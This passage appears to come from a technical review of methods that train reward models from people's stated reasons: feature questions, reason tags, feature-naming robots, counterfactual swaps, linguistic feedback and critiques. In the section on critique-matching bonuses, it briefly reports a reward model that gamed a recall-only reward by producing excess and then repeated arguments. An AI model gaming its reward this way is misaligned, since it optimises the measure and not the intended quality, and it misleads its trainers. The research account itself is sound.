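The effort of answering feature questions is harder to assess, because Basu and colleagues compared the methods on equal numbers of questions and reported no answering times. Participants rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and were willing to answer them even if it meant extra work. Cakmak and Thomaz had found that people considered feature questions the smartest kind a robot could ask, but found it easiest to judge whether the robot had done a task correctly.

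Asking which feature decided the choice is probably worth the extra time. A choice among seven features can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, in addition to the one bit from the comparison. The person has also already watched both drives, so naming a feature probably takes less time than judging a new pair. With actual timings, a program could calculate whether to ask. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its expected information, and stop asking when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty.

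This method is practical only when people understand the features. "Speed" and "distance to other cars" are easy to understand, and the students in the study were comfortable with the list. But a feature that a neural network has learned from camera images may have no name for people to pick.

### Reason tags without a direct link to the score

Naming a feature helped Basu's program partly because the answer acted directly on that feature's weight. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons less directly. People compared clips of a simulated off-road robot and ticked one or more tags to explain their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A neural network then learned from 350 of these comparisons to predict both the choice and the tags. The two predictions share a layer of the network, so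 the tags can influence which information the network uses, but ticking "safe clearance" doesn't force its score to rise with clearance.

The researchers also tried a remedy that needs no extra labels, a smoothing penalty on scores that are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, followed by how often three annotators preferred its route in blind comparisons. The two columns differ in how much weight the learned reward had relative to the task reward.

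| Reward model trained on | Learned reward at 0.1 | Learned reward at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7%, 33.1% | 65.0%, 23.1% |
| Choices and reason tags | 73.3%, 65.4% | 68.3%, 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothing penalty | 75.0%, 68.3% | 81.7%, 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3%, 67.2% | 73.3%, 80.0% |

The tags look much better than choices alone, but the smoothing penalty did at least as well without them. Adding tags to the penalty raised the success rate at one setting and lowered it at the other, though the combination kept the robot farthest from obstacles at both. Some of these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. A developer would still want to try the penalty before paying people to tick tags.

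### Robots that name the feature themselves

The robot can also supply the feature and let the person show how to handle it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learned from demonstrations to carry a mug across a table. It had to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrating all these goals at once may neglect one.

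The method looks for the neglected feature by checking how much the demonstrations vary on each one. If a person always keeps the mug upright but passes the laptop at widely varying distances, they probably weren't attending to the laptop. They might instead not care about it, and the demonstrations can't distinguish the two. So the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. The learning algorithm then relies mainly on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the original ones for the others.

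Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it first showed the route it would take. In the third, it named the feature, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one. The reward measure ranges from the worst test route to the best.

| Condition | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | Time per demonstration |
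|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 s |
| Robot shows its route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 s |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 s |

Only naming the feature improved the learned reward, and the difference from the other two conditions was significant. But the improvement depended on the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations from the third condition also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told the person what to focus on. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the gain came from better demonstrations and how much from giving the algorithm the feature to learn from them.

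People told to focus on the laptop didn't, on average, keep the mug much farther from it. Some took the request to mean a safe working distance and moved the mug closer than before, while others kept it as far away as they could. The robot had told them which feature its question was about but not what kind of answer it needed. Basu's double question largely avoids this problem, because the choice between two drives shows whether the person prefers more or less of the feature.

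Naming the feature also did not measurably reduce mental load. On a standard workload questionnaire, neither the total score nor any of its parts, including mental demand, differed significantly between conditions. The time per demonstration did not differ significantly either. Five people preferred the robot that named the feature, five preferred the one that showed its route, and two preferred no guidance.

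The result was better when the robot asked for comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) kept the weights for well-taught features, discarded what the robot had inferred about the neglected one, and let the robot ask people to choose between two routes. In half of the conditions, the robot also named the neglected feature and asked people to focus on it. Because this set the reason before the choice, people didn't have to give one afterwards.

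With 12 people and 10 comparisons per task, naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward, and workload fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. Physical demand was 3.8, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who guided the arm by hand. The researchers again supplied the correct feature, so the study doesn't show what happens if the robot names the wrong one. The robot also took its own instruction into account when choosing pairs to compare, so some of the improvement may again have come from easier comparisons.

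Focusing on one feature hurts learning later on. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few comparisons and then declined. A person who judges only the distance to the laptop doesn't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. One participant noticed the problem and wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested when to do so or whether changing the instruction midway would make the questions harder.

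## Treating what a person leaves unmentioned as irrelevant

Merker's robot told people which feature to concentrate on. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead asked people which features had mattered to them, and treated the ones they left out as irrelevant. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, the program assumes that weight didn't matter, so the person would have made the same choice if the two mushrooms had swapped weights. In simulations and in a study with 36 people, this gave more accurate rewards from fewer pairs. But the same assumption can teach a robot that breaking vases doesn't matter if nobody mentions them.

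### Scoring the whole option and each feature

The reward is again a sum of separate feature scores. For every pair of options, the person says which one they prefer overall and then which they prefer on each feature, for example whether they prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B.

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the person's answers. For the overall choice, the loss is −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the option the person chose. The loss for a feature has the same form but uses only that feature's score. The program adds the two:

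loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole options + β × loss on features

Peng and colleagues tried different values of β between 0 and 1 and found that 0.5 worked best.

Suppose a person prefers a slow, clean route to a fast, dirty one, but likes the speed of the fast route. A correct model gives the slow route 2 points for cleanliness and −1 for slowness. A confused model gives it 0 for cleanliness and 1 for slowness. Both models put the slow route ahead by 1 point, so both have a loss of 0.31 on the overall choice. On the features, the correct model's loss is 0.44 and the confused model's is 2.01, because the confused model predicts that the person likes slowness. With β at 0.5, the total losses are 0.38 and 1.16, so training favours the correct model.

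The feature answers show the direction of each preference. Learning how much cleanliness matters compared with speed still requires the overall choices. The feature questions also have no "I don't mind" option. In the simulations, the program recorded anything other than a preference for A as a preference for B, even on a feature with no effect on the reward.

### Swapping the unmentioned features

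In the second step, the person describes in words what mattered to the choice. The program treats every other feature as irrelevant, swaps its values between the two options and keeps the person's original preference as the label.

In the paper's example, each option has two features. Option A is (0, 1) and option B is (10, 2). The person prefers A and mentions only the first feature, which might be the amount of poison. The program swaps the second feature's values and adds to the training data a comparison in which the person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1).

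Let x be A's lead from the poison content and y its lead from the other feature, which may be negative. The original comparison requires x + y to be greater than zero, and the new one requires the same of x − y. Together they require x to be greater than the absolute value of y, so the unmentioned feature can count for something but can't outweigh the poison. For any given x, though, the combined loss on the two comparisons is smallest when y is zero. Without other evidence, training therefore shrinks the unmentioned feature's weight towards zero, and the program ends up treating the stated reason as the only one.

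With k unmentioned features, the program can swap or leave each one, which gives up to 2^k − 1 new comparisons besides the original. If a person names one of six features, k is 5 and the maximum is 31. The number is usually smaller because swapping two equal values changes nothing. If each feature has three equally likely values, the average is about 12. All of these comparisons rest on one remark, so if the person left out something important, many of them can be wrong.

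### Mushrooms and flights

The mushrooms in the first experiment had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. Peng and colleagues created rewards that depended on one, three or all six features and simulated a person who answered every question correctly. They measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the truly best mushroom.

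The full method needed the fewest pairs to reach an accurate reward, and plain comparisons did worst. Removing either the feature comparisons or the swaps made the results slightly worse. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, as expected, because more features could then be swapped. The researchers report that both parts helped with all three kinds of reward. This is puzzling for rewards that depend on all six features, because a person who names all six leaves nothing to swap.

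The second experiment used real descriptions from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), in which pairs of online workers played a customer and a booking assistant. The customer was given made-up preferences over eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops, and described which of three flights they wanted. Peng and colleagues took 20 sets of preferences and their descriptions, turned each choice among three flights into two comparisons, and had the language model GPT-4 mark which features each description mentioned. The full method again needed fewer pairs of flights to learn an accurate reward than learning from plain comparisons did, though some of the gain may have come from its feature comparisons.

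In these data, the features a customer left unmentioned usually still mattered to them. Lin and colleagues drew each feature's weight at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so on average 6.4 of the 8 features mattered to the customer. Yet many customers mentioned only one or two, as in "cheapest one please". They observed that people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about, so the unmentioned features were probably less important.

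Assuming that unmentioned features are irrelevant can still be useful when there is little data, even if the assumption is false. If a program has no data on whether a customer likes or dislikes long stops, its average estimate for that weight is zero, and it ranks flights as if stops didn't matter. But its estimate changes readily after the customer's next choice, whereas a program trained on swapped comparisons needs new choices that outweigh those comparisons.

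Lin and colleagues kept the uncertainty in their program, which treats a customer's remark partly as a reference to a particular flight and partly as a description of what the customer likes. The program picked the best of three new flights 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent when it used only the flight the customer meant and 57.8 per cent when it used only the description.

### Thirty-six people and three kinds of question

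In the human study, Peng and colleagues split 36 people into three groups of 12, and each person judged 30 pairs of mushrooms. The first group gave plain comparisons, the second added feature comparisons, and the third added both those and a description. Rewards trained on the third group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered.

The participants had a chart of the reward in front of them and had learned to calculate each mushroom's score, so they could see which features didn't affect it. Because they were working from the chart rather than their own tastes, the study shows that people can report reasons they have been given, but it doesn't test whether people notice and mention everything they care about.

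The table compares the two groups that gave extra labels with the group that gave plain comparisons.

| Measure | Feature comparisons | Feature comparisons and description |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of describing preferences | harder (p = 0.02) | no significant difference (p = 0.43) |
| Frustration | more (p = 0.01) | no significant difference (p = 0.19) |
| Time | longer (p = 0.03) | no significant difference (p = 0.41) |

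Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But by their account, the people who wrote descriptions also answered the feature questions. If so, they made 210 choices and wrote 30 descriptions, while the plain group made 30 choices. That very likely took more effort. The groups were small, so the people who wrote descriptions may simply have been faster or more patient.

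A non-significant difference also doesn't mean there was no difference. The test statistic for time implies that people who wrote descriptions were slower by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 0.94 standard deviations slower. If plain comparisons took 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, the result would be compatible with the extra labels adding seven and a half minutes. To show that the labels add little time, the researchers would have had to decide how much extra time was acceptable and show that the whole interval lay below that limit.

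Merker and colleagues had the same difficulty. People who compared routes rated their workload about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than those who guided the arm by hand, but even that gap was not significant with 12 people in each group.

Both of Peng's mushroom experiments compared the methods on equal numbers of pairs. Nobody has measured whether an hour spent on descriptions and feature questions is more useful than an hour spent on plain comparisons.

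### The broken vase

To apply the method to a side effect, suppose a person values an intact vase at 10 points and a fast route at 2. They watch two routes, prefer the fast one and give speed as their only reason.

If the robot broke the vase on both routes, the person had no reason to mention it. Peng and colleagues considered letting an unmentioned feature take any possible value, which assumes that it is irrelevant in general. That could produce a comparison in which the person prefers a fast route with a broken vase to a slow route with an intact one, when they would actually prefer the slow route by 8 points. Peng and colleagues chose the more cautious rule of swapping only values that appear in the pair. Swapping "broken" for "broken" changes nothing, so the program learns nothing about vases, true or false.

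The cautious rule fails when the vase broke on only one route and the person didn't notice. If it broke on the slow route, the swap creates the same false comparison, in which the fast route with the broken vase is preferred. A plain comparison would have done better here because it keeps evidence that the swap cancels. The broken vase would have counted against the rejected slow route, and the robot might have learned some penalty for it.

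If the vase broke on the fast route instead, the plain comparison wrongly suggests that the person likes broken vases. The swap helps by pulling the weight back to zero, but the robot still has no reason to protect the vase.

The researchers' caution also applies only to the data they create. Their reward model uses the same weight for a feature in every situation, so a vase that seemed unimportant in one comparison loses value everywhere. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes a more flexible approach. People compare two situations and say in which one the robot better respects a feature, and they can also say whether that feature depends on context.

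Peng's full method partly protects against this, because it also asks about each feature separately. A person who overlooked the vase would still be asked which route they preferred for its effect on the vase, and their answer would push the weight on that feature up while the swaps pulled it towards zero. This works only if the vase is on the list of features, and it relies on the feature questions, which people found slower and more frustrating.

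### When the person isn't trying to teach

What a person leaves unmentioned is informative if they choose their words to teach the program and leave out only what doesn't matter. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. In their example, someone walks along a pavement beside a lawn, and the robot must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is just trying to get somewhere is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, the robot puts the chance that the grass is forbidden at two thirds if it assumes the person isn't teaching, and at 100% if it assumes they are.

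Milli and Dragan proved that wrongly assuming a person is teaching never gives a better result than wrongly assuming they aren't. The proof requires that the robot respond optimally to the behaviour it assumes, and that teaching work at least as well as ordinary behaviour on a robot that doesn't expect teaching. They also tested robots that made each assumption on routes from 60 people. Even when people had been told to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse, though not significantly. The risk may be smaller for spoken descriptions, which are more clearly meant to inform than routes are. But someone who says "that one was faster" may only be answering the question.

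### Checking what silence means

A program can show people its conclusions instead of treating what they leave unmentioned as irrelevant. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports two studies that did this, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. After each choice, the program displayed its inferences about the three features on which the options differed most. Some participants could remove an inference, and others could change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

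On the dilemmas, removing inferences improved predictions of people's other choices by 4.5 percentage points, and changing inferences improved them by 2.3. On films, changing inferences improved predictions by 2.6 points, but removing them did not help. People preferred the summaries based on their edits in all four cases, including the one where predictions did not improve, so their approval is not good evidence of accuracy. This check would also miss a vase that broke on both routes, because the program shows only features on which the options differ.

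Merker and colleagues treat the features a person neglects as unknown rather than irrelevant. Their program has the robot ask about those features, and it holds the weights of features irrelevant to the task near zero. In simulations, the combination improved the learned reward by 13 per cent after five comparisons, relative to a standard method. Holding the irrelevant weights near zero helped less on its own, so much of the gain came from treating neglected features as unknown. A language model classifies features as relevant or irrelevant based on a description of the task, so it would probably classify a vase as relevant even if the person never mentioned one.

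Language models make mistakes too, which is a reason not to rely on their judgements completely. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark which parts of a robot's surroundings were relevant to an instruction. The model identified all the relevant parts when instructions were clear, but only 91 per cent when they were vague, such as "Stay away". Deleting everything marked irrelevant worked badly when the marks came from the language model. Penalising the reward for depending on those parts worked much better.

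Swapping is also harder with text. A program can exchange the weights of two mushrooms, but Peng and colleagues note that it can't easily exchange the toxicity of two written answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gets around this by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. If a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, these ties train it not to reward them when the answer is off topic. They don't show whether a person who didn't mention formatting cared about it in an on-topic answer.

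## Reasons given in the person's own words

Free text isn't limited to a fixed list of features or error categories, but a program has to interpret it. In simulations, Hwang and colleagues used written reasons to train a reward model to judge a cube by its size instead of its colour, although a program had written all the reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used critiques from people in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, and their reward model became about two percentage points more accurate.

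### From a remark to a set of weights

The earlier distinction between evaluative, imperative and descriptive remarks comes from *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, by Sumers and colleagues. Their program can learn from all three. It reduces each remark to a sentiment, which is a number for how positive or negative the remark is, and a target, which is the set of features the remark concerns. It assumes that the two are related like this:

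ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

Here ζ is the sentiment, each w is the unknown weight that the person gives a feature, and each f is that feature's share of the target. The shares add up to one. The program starts with an estimate of zero for every weight and a variance of 25, and it gives the noise a variance of 0.5. After the first remark, Bayes' rule changes each estimate to

wᵢ = ζ × 25fᵢ / (25(f₁² + f₂² + …) + 0.5)

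Suppose a robot wastes time in the kitchen and then crosses the hall, where it dirties a rug and bumps a shoe rack. Its owner says "Bad idea, driving over the rug in the hall", and the program scores the remark's sentiment as −10. The weights the program learns depend on how it interprets the remark.

| Reading | Target | Slowness | Rug | Shoe rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | everything on the route | −9.4 | −9.4 | −9.4 |
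| Imperative | everything the robot did in the hall | 0 | −9.6 | −9.6 |
| Descriptive | the rug | 0 | −9.8 | 0 |

Under the evaluative reading, the program treats the sentiment as the average of the three weights, so each feature gets nearly the full −10. Under the imperative reading, it no longer attributes the disapproval to slowness but still attributes it to the shoe rack. Only the descriptive reading gives the correct attribution.

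The program chooses a reading with a classifier that the researchers trained on 685 labelled remarks. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86, so it misread a noticeable minority. When it mistakes a descriptive remark for an evaluative one, the error moves the robot from the bottom row of the table to the top. The program finds the targets with hand-written lists of synonyms, such as "pink", "magenta" and "purple". This was practical because the task had only three colours and three shapes.

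### Teachers with a message box

In that task, a player steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds at a time to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The player couldn't see the values, but a second player could and sent messages after each round. The 208 participants formed 104 pairs, and each pair played ten rounds.

Teachers made evaluative remarks in 63 per cent of rounds, descriptive ones in 34 per cent and imperative ones in 6 per cent. They tended to begin with descriptions, volunteering reasons while the learner still needed them, and to switch to praise or criticism as the learner improved.

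The researchers then paired 148 new people with three artificial learners. A literal version of the program, which worked as described above, averaged 34.7 per cent of the highest possible score, and a small neural network trained on the earlier games averaged 35.0 per cent. A "pragmatic" version of the program with two extra rules averaged 42.8 per cent. Human learners averaged 44.3 per cent, but they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round.

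None of these learners was compared with one that had a plain approve-or-disapprove button. The closest comparison is a separate test in which the learners received only one kind of remark from the recorded games. The pragmatic version scored 58.2 per cent with descriptive remarks, 50.4 with evaluative ones and 31.7 with imperative ones, so reasons led to scores about 8 points higher than verdicts did. But the literal version scored only 40.6 with the same descriptive remarks, so much of their benefit came from the pragmatic version's two extra rules.

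Those rules suit praise better than complaints, so a program that learns mainly from disapproval would need different ones. One rule treats a remark without a clear sentiment as positive, with a value of 15, because "pink circles" usually meant "get the pink circles". "You drove over the rug" has no obviously negative word in it, so the robot would probably learn a positive weight for rugs. The other rule lowers the weight of every feature that the teacher did not mention, using a sentiment of −30. After "rugs are bad", the robot would therefore give slowness and the shoe rack lower weights than the rug. This rule did little harm in the game because teachers seldom described anything as bad. The neural network also handled such remarks wrongly.

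### Turning a reason into a direction

Hwang and colleagues use T5, an existing language model, instead of lists of features and synonyms. T5 converts the reason and the task description each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A separate network, the only part that training changes, converts each recorded movement of the robot into a vector of the same length.

Call the movement's vector φ, the task's vector θ and the reason's vector ψ. The score of a movement is the dot product φ·θ, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The method then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it, which splits the score as well:

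score from the reason = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / |ψ|²

score from the remainder = φ·θ − score from the reason

The score from the reason has to predict the person's choice by itself, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts it from the total score. In the strict variant, training also adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two options' remainders. The looser variant only requires the reason to account for more of the difference than the remainder does. Both variants include a term that keeps the reason from accounting for the whole score.

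In a simplified example, each movement is represented by two numbers that count equally towards the task. The first measures the direction of the reason, "the cube is larger", and the second measures everything else. A person prefers a movement with a large red cube to one with a small blue cube. A reward model that relies on colour might represent the movements as (0, 2) and (0, 0). The total scores are 2 and 0, so its ordinary loss is 0.13. Under the new rules, however, the reason scores are both 0, which gives a loss of 0.69, and the remainders differ by 2, which adds a penalty of 4. If the network instead represents the movements as (2, 0) and (0, 0), the loss is 0.13 again and there is no penalty. Training therefore moves whatever distinguishes the two cubes into the direction of the reason.

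The network could still learn colour instead of size, because the vector for "larger" comes from text and nothing connects it to the size of a cube at the start of training. If the larger cube were red in every example, the network could store redness in the reason's direction and satisfy both requirements.

A second task makes this much harder. In the experiments, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up but blue when the robot had to place it in a bin. The same sentence explained the choices in both tasks, so the same direction had to predict both, as size does but redness doesn't. A network could learn "red when picking, blue when placing", but that is a more complicated rule. The reason seems to help the reward model mainly by marking judgements in different tasks as having the same cause. Hwang and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, but they don't report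 how the method does on a single task, where it should help little if this explanation is right.

### What happened when the colours changed

The main experiment had four simulated tasks: picking up, pushing, placing and pulling the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the other two. After training, the researchers swapped the colours and counted how often each reward model still scored the movement with the larger cube higher.

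They compared their two variants with three baselines. Two were ordinary Bradley-Terry models, one for each task separately and one for all the tasks together. The third adapted the method of Peng and colleagues to data without a list of features. It trained the preferred movement to match the reason better but did nothing to stop the remainder from explaining the choice too.

The table averages the reported accuracies over the tasks. The reward model received each cube's colour, size and position as numbers in the "measurements" columns, and camera images in the "images" columns.

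| Method | Measurements, 2 tasks | Measurements, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, one model per task | 68.5% | 80.6% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Choices only, shared model | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reason as an extra target | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| Strict variant | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| Looser variant | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

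The benefit is clearest with images. The separate model for pulling chose correctly in 5.3 per cent of pairs after the swap, so it relied almost entirely on colour. With measurements and four tasks, the strict variant beat the shared model without reasons by less than two points, and the looser variant did worse than that model. Each figure comes from only three training runs, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

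When the inputs are measurements, a developer could also delete the one for colour. Tien and colleagues found that the performance of their simulated reaching arm improved almost linearly as they removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles. Colour is harder to remove from an image while leaving size intact.

The reward model has to learn both that size explains the choice and that nothing else does. When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on the remainder, accuracy with measurements fell from 87 to 73 per cent with two tasks and from 88 to 75 per cent with four. The weak results of the adapted Peng method also suggest that mentioning the reason isn't enough.

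Another experiment used background colour as the coincidental cue. In one pushing task, the better movements had a blue background and the worse ones a grey one. A second pushing task, with a wall in the way, reversed the colours. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the shared model without reasons was right in 36.7 per cent of pairs in the first task and 22.7 per cent in the second. The strict variant reached 71.3 and 76.0 per cent, and the looser one 79.3 and 90.0. The looser variant probably did best here because the reasons varied from pair to pair and the movements differed in ways that the stated reason didn't cover.

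### One sentence for every comparison

In most of the cube experiments, every pair had the same reason, "the cube is larger", so a person could have written it once for the whole dataset. Labelling then takes very little work, but this is an unusually easy case. The repetition may also explain why the method worked almost as well with only a quarter of the reasons. With two tasks, that reduction lowered the strict variant's accuracy on picking from 82.0 to 78.3 per cent, while its accuracy on placing stayed at 94.0.

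Collecting more choices was a poor substitute for collecting reasons. The strict variant reached 73.3 per cent on picking with 200 pairs, while the shared model without reasons reached only 69.3 per cent with 2,000. On placing, the figures were 74.7 and 76.7 per cent, so 200 pairs with reasons worked roughly as well as 2,000 without them. The comparison is only rough, because the shared model did better on placing with 1,000 pairs than with 2,000.

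The wording mattered little. When the researchers replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, including "object is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked", the strict variant improved slightly, from 82.0 to 86.7 per cent on picking and from 94.0 to 96.7 per cent on placing.

For the pushing tasks, a program chose each reason from a short list of sentences, such as "pushes puck closer to goal", that each stood for one component of the true reward. The program was most likely to pick the component that contributed most to the better movement's higher reward, much as in Basu's model of how people name a feature. It sometimes picked a minor cause, as people do, but it never named something outside the true reward. Hwang and colleagues list noisy or costly reasons from real people as a limitation, and they didn't test false reasons.

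They also didn't test complaints about side effects, which may be harder for this method. The score from the reason includes the factor ψ·θ, the overlap between the reason and the task description. In the cube tasks the overlap was built in, because the task was to pick up "the larger cube" and the reason was that the cube was larger. But task descriptions don't normally mention side effects. If the task is "push the box to the door" and the reason is "it dirtied the rug", the two vectors may overlap very little. With no overlap, the reason would have no influence on the score. In practice the overlap is unlikely to be exactly zero, and the network can compensate for a small one by making φ·ψ larger. Still, someone who wants to use the method for side effects should probably add a phrase such as "without damaging anything" to the task description and check whether it helps.

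### Critiques that a reward model has to match

A reward model that is a language model can write its own reasons, which allows a different use of text. Wang and colleagues work with reward models that read two answers, write a short critique of both and pick the better one. Developers usually train such a model by rewarding it when its pick agrees with a person's. Because there are only two options, the model can often be right for a bad reason. In one of the paper's examples, the model and the person prefer the same answer about the French Revolution, but the model prefers it for its better structure and the person because the other answer contains historical errors.

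Models often pick correctly but give a flawed critique. On a set of general questions, 26 per cent of the correct picks by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a flawed critique, compared with 34 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a small specialised reward model. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics problems, where guessing the answer is much harder.

The remedy is to give the model a bonus when its critique makes the same main points as a person's. The reward is −1 for output in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong pick, 1 for a right pick, and up to 2 for a right pick with a matching critique. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, lists the main arguments in both critiques and counts those that match in both meaning and the answer they favour. It calculates an F1 score from these counts, and the model gets the bonus if the score is above 0.5.

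Suppose the person's only argument was the historical errors. If a critique mentions the errors and the structure, one of its two arguments matches. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.67 and it gets the bonus. A critique that mentions the errors and three other arguments has a precision of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.4, and gets no bonus. The researchers first tried recall alone, which would have given both critiques a perfect score, and the reward model produced far too many arguments. Later it learned to repeat the same argument, so they added a check for repetition.

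The matching depends heavily on having the person's critique. Wang and colleagues judged 49 critiques by hand and compared their verdicts with GPT-5 mini's. GPT-5 mini agreed with them on 42, or 86 per cent, when it had the person's critique to refer to, but on only 24 when it didn't. With a sample of 49, the true rate of agreement with the critique available could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 93 per cent. An error in matching either withholds a bonus that the model earned or rewards a reason that the person didn't give.

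People had written critiques for 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs, or 22 per cent. For the rest, another model predicted the bonus, and the researchers kept retraining that model because the reward model's critiques changed during training. When they instead gave the bonus only to pairs with human critiques, the results were worse than with no bonus, which they attribute to inconsistent rewards. Hwang's method didn't have this problem when most of the reasons were missing, but developers can't assume that other methods will also work with missing reasons.

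Wang and colleagues tested the smaller of their two reward models on seven benchmarks with and without the bonus. Accuracy was higher with the bonus on all seven, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The paper reports averages of 61.6 per cent without the bonus and 64.8 with it, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4, so the average gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The effect on a language model trained on these rewards looks larger. Four language-model judges rated its answers better than those of a model trained with the right-or-wrong version in 52 per cent of comparisons, and worse in 39 per cent.

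This comparison, like Peng's experiments, holds the number of pairs constant but not the labelling effort. Wang and colleagues call good human critiques expensive and hard to collect, but they don't report how long a critique takes to write.

### Critiques that a language model learns from

A critique can also train the model that produced the answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques because a right-or-wrong reward doesn't show where the answer went wrong. The critiques are available only during training, because users want a good answer the first time.

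In their first method, the model answers a question, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes the revised answer more likely as a response to the original question without the critique. The strength of the change depends on how much better the revised answer is than the average first attempt. If two of eight first attempts are right, their average score is 0.25, and a correct revision counts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average score of the revised answers, which is the more usual choice, would leave 1 − 1 = 0 when the critiques are so good that every revision succeeds, and the model would learn nothing.

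The second method keeps the usual reward and also trains the model to predict the critique. This teaches the model to recognise its mistakes, even on questions where it never reaches a correct answer. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct after training.

| Task | Right-or-wrong reward only | Learning from revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
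| Shortest path through a grid | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains were large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Critiques had little effect unless the training objective included them. When the model only received them between attempts and otherwise trained on rewards, its first attempts were correct 35.2 per cent of the time on the logic puzzles and 38.4 per cent on the grids, no better than without critiques.

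Song and colleagues also compared reasons directly with bare verdicts. They replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct, and left the rest of the first method unchanged. The model did clearly worse on the logic puzzles and MATH500.

But the critiques contained more than reasons. In one example, the model had answered that a grid had no route to the destination. The critique gave a reason this was wrong, that a certain move was allowed, and then gave the answer by listing every step of a correct route. In the terms of Sumers and colleagues, the listed route is imperative. The critic was also a much larger language model than the learner, with 235 billion parameters against 8 billion, so some of the improvement probably came from copying a better problem solver. Testing critiques that locate the error without giving the solution would show how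 much the reason helps on its own.

No person wrote any of this text. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisier and more subjective, and to need filtering. Their results show what accurate, detailed critiques can do when they are very easy to get, but they are harder to get from people.

### Reasons that people invent afterwards

A more basic objection is that people may not know why they preferred something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by citing differences that didn't exist.

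Wu tested something similar with the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of answers, picked the better one and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. This person was then shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate.

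The explanations people gave for swapped answers were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer couldn't filter them out by length or speed. Some were invented, some described the answer the person had really chosen, and others were too vague to classify as either.

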